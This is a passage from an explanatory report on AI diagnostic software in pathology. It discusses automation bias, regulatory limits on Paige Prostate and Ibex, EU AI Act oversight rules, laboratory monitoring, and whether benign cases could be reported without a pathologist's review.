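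In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. If software flags four of five anomalies, and a reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms also dismisses one of those four, the laboratory will find three of the five. This overall detection rate of 60% is the software's rate multiplied by the reviewer's (0.8 × 0.75). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* lists alert fatigue and loss of skill among the risks of working with software.

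Most automation bias experiments contain far more wrong advice than a laboratory would get from software that is nearly always right. The program in Rosbach and colleagues' study made substantial errors on about half of the images. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the mammography test set had false negatives and 14 had false positives. Readers who see frequent errors have reason to stay alert, so automation bias per error may be higher in a laboratory where the software is rarely wrong, although there will be far fewer errors.

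One remedy is to add slides with known anomalies to the review queue. If staff add two each working day, reviewers see anomalies more often, and after a year the laboratory has about 500 results from which to estimate the share of anomalies its reviewers catch. The added slides need a mark that reviewers can't see, so that nobody reports them as a patient's.

### What the rules require

Paige Prostate is authorized in the US for use after the pathologist's initial review of the slide, according to *Paige Prostate*, its entry in AccessGUDID, the official US device database. If the program detects suspicious tissue, it gives the coordinates of the single most suspicious spot. On a slide with a floater from another man's tumour, that spot might be the floater, leaving the patient's own smaller cancer unmarked.

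Under the program's indications, pathologists should also use it only alongside their complete standard evaluation of the slide, and its output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis", according to the consultancy Innolitics. The indications cover only paraffin-embedded prostate needle biopsies with the routine stain, so they exclude frozen sections and surgical specimens. Ibex Prostate Detect, a later US product, has a similar role. The company's announcement on Business Wire describes it as a way to find tumours that the pathologist may have missed.

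The evidence in Articulate Pro for saving stains and time came from pathologists who read with the software from the start. American laboratories that follow the authorized use of Paige Prostate may save less, because the pathologist must still complete a first reading without the software.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. The degree of oversight depends on the risk and on how autonomously the system works, so the article does not require a person to review every result.

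The requirement does not yet apply to diagnostic software. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that they moved the start date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

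Professional guidance puts more weight on review by a second pathologist. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) strongly recommends that laboratories have procedures for reviewing cases and carry out the reviews in time to benefit the patient. Four further statements advise laboratories to document the procedures, monitor the results, act on poor agreement, and use published grading criteria that often have fewer categories. The College says reviews should ideally happen before the diagnosis is final, and the reviewer should be independent and at least as expert as the first pathologist.

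*Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026) makes six statements. None mentions AI, although the panel had asked whether AI affects the rate of errors. The literature search ended in October 2024, before most of the reader studies above came out. The guideline is also about misreading slides, not misidentified specimens.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Before relying on a program, a laboratory can run it alongside routine work without letting it influence any diagnosis. This shows how often the program fails on the tissue folds, stains and specimen types that the laboratory handles. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends such a trial, together with a policy for cases in which pathologist and program disagree. Accuracy can also change later, and *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* advises laboratories to monitor programs after changes in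 scanners, stains, software or patients.

Rising agreement between pathologists and software may mean that the software has improved or that pathologists have become more willing to accept its answers. Articulate Pro has a similar problem because it measured the software against the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made after seeing the software's output. If a pathologist accepted an incorrect "benign" result, the study would count the software as correct.

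Blind readings avoid this. If a pathologist reads ten randomly chosen software-negative slides a day without seeing the output, the laboratory will have 2,500 readings after 250 days. If those readings found no missed disease, the rule for zero failures would put the miss rate below about 1.2 per 1,000 software-negative slides. The readings also help show whether pathologists are losing skill.

Under the FDA's medical device reporting rule, a hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have contributed to, and must tell the manufacturer about any serious injury. The manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, along with malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These duties cover user errors, so they still apply when a pathologist has signed the diagnostic report. In the European Union, manufacturers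 of diagnostic tests report serious incidents to national authorities, and incidents include harm from a medical decision based on a test result.

Duties to report harm probably miss most failures caused by anomalies. A pathologist who sees that the software has marked a floater dismisses the mark, so there is no harm to report. If a specimen swap harms a patient, staff will trace the labelling error but may never record that the software confirmed the wrong diagnosis. Laboratories would need to log these failures themselves, with the slide and software version, for makers to learn from them.

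### Reporting negative cases without review

The dispute over unreviewed reports is mainly about negative cases, because they are numerous and take up pathologists' time. Supporters cite the shortage of pathologists and the Berlin estimate, based on stomach and colon biopsies, that software could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically.

Supporters can also argue that human review sometimes lowers accuracy. The software in the lung trial was right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists who used it were right in 91.7%. If readers also look less carefully at images the software has cleared, as in the mammography study, their review adds less safety than it appears to.

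Some automated systems outside tissue pathology are allowed to work without human review of every case. The cervical screening system can set aside up to a quarter of slides, and IDx-DR, which analyzes eye photographs, has had FDA authorization since 2018 to give a screening result without a specialist's reading. Neither Paige Prostate nor Ibex Prostate Detect has a comparable role in its US indications.

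Both precedents come from screening, in which patients usually return for another test after a set period. But doctors normally take a biopsy because something already looks suspicious, and a benign result may end the investigation. A false "cancer" result usually leads to further checks before treatment, while a false "benign" result may not lead to any.

The results from Articulate Pro are also a reason not to leave negatives unreviewed. When pathologists read first, the software classified 54 cases as benign, but the final diagnosis was cancer in two of them and suspicious for cancer in nine. When pathologists used the software from the start, it classified 120 cases as benign, and the final diagnosis was suspicious in six. Pathologists often disagree about the "suspicious" category, so some of these diagnoses may be errors by the pathologists. But repeat biopsies have found cancer in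 about a third of patients with a suspicious diagnosis, and a program that reported these cases as benign would have removed the reason for a repeat biopsy.

Another objection is accountability. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* argues that pathologists carry the final legal responsibility for a report and cannot delegate it to AI. Albert reports that the College of American Pathologists told a US House subcommittee in February 2026 that "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses". This argument depends on current law, and legislators could make someone else responsible.

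Specimen and labelling anomalies are a stronger objection to automated diagnosis, because accuracy on sound slides does not prevent the errors they cause. Even a program that read every slide correctly would report a benign result for a man with cancer if the laboratory had swapped his biopsy cores with a healthy man's or the needle had missed the tumour. A pathologist might not catch either error, but could at least notice that the benign result does not fit the patient's history.

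Part of that check does not require opening the slide. A laboratory could allow unreviewed reports only when the history gives no strong reason to expect cancer, the recorded organ and stain match the image, and neither the quality check nor the novelty score flags the slide for review. This would still miss small floaters and swaps between two low-risk patients. Fewer cases would also qualify, perhaps far fewer for prostate biopsies, because most men have one after a suspicious blood test or scan.
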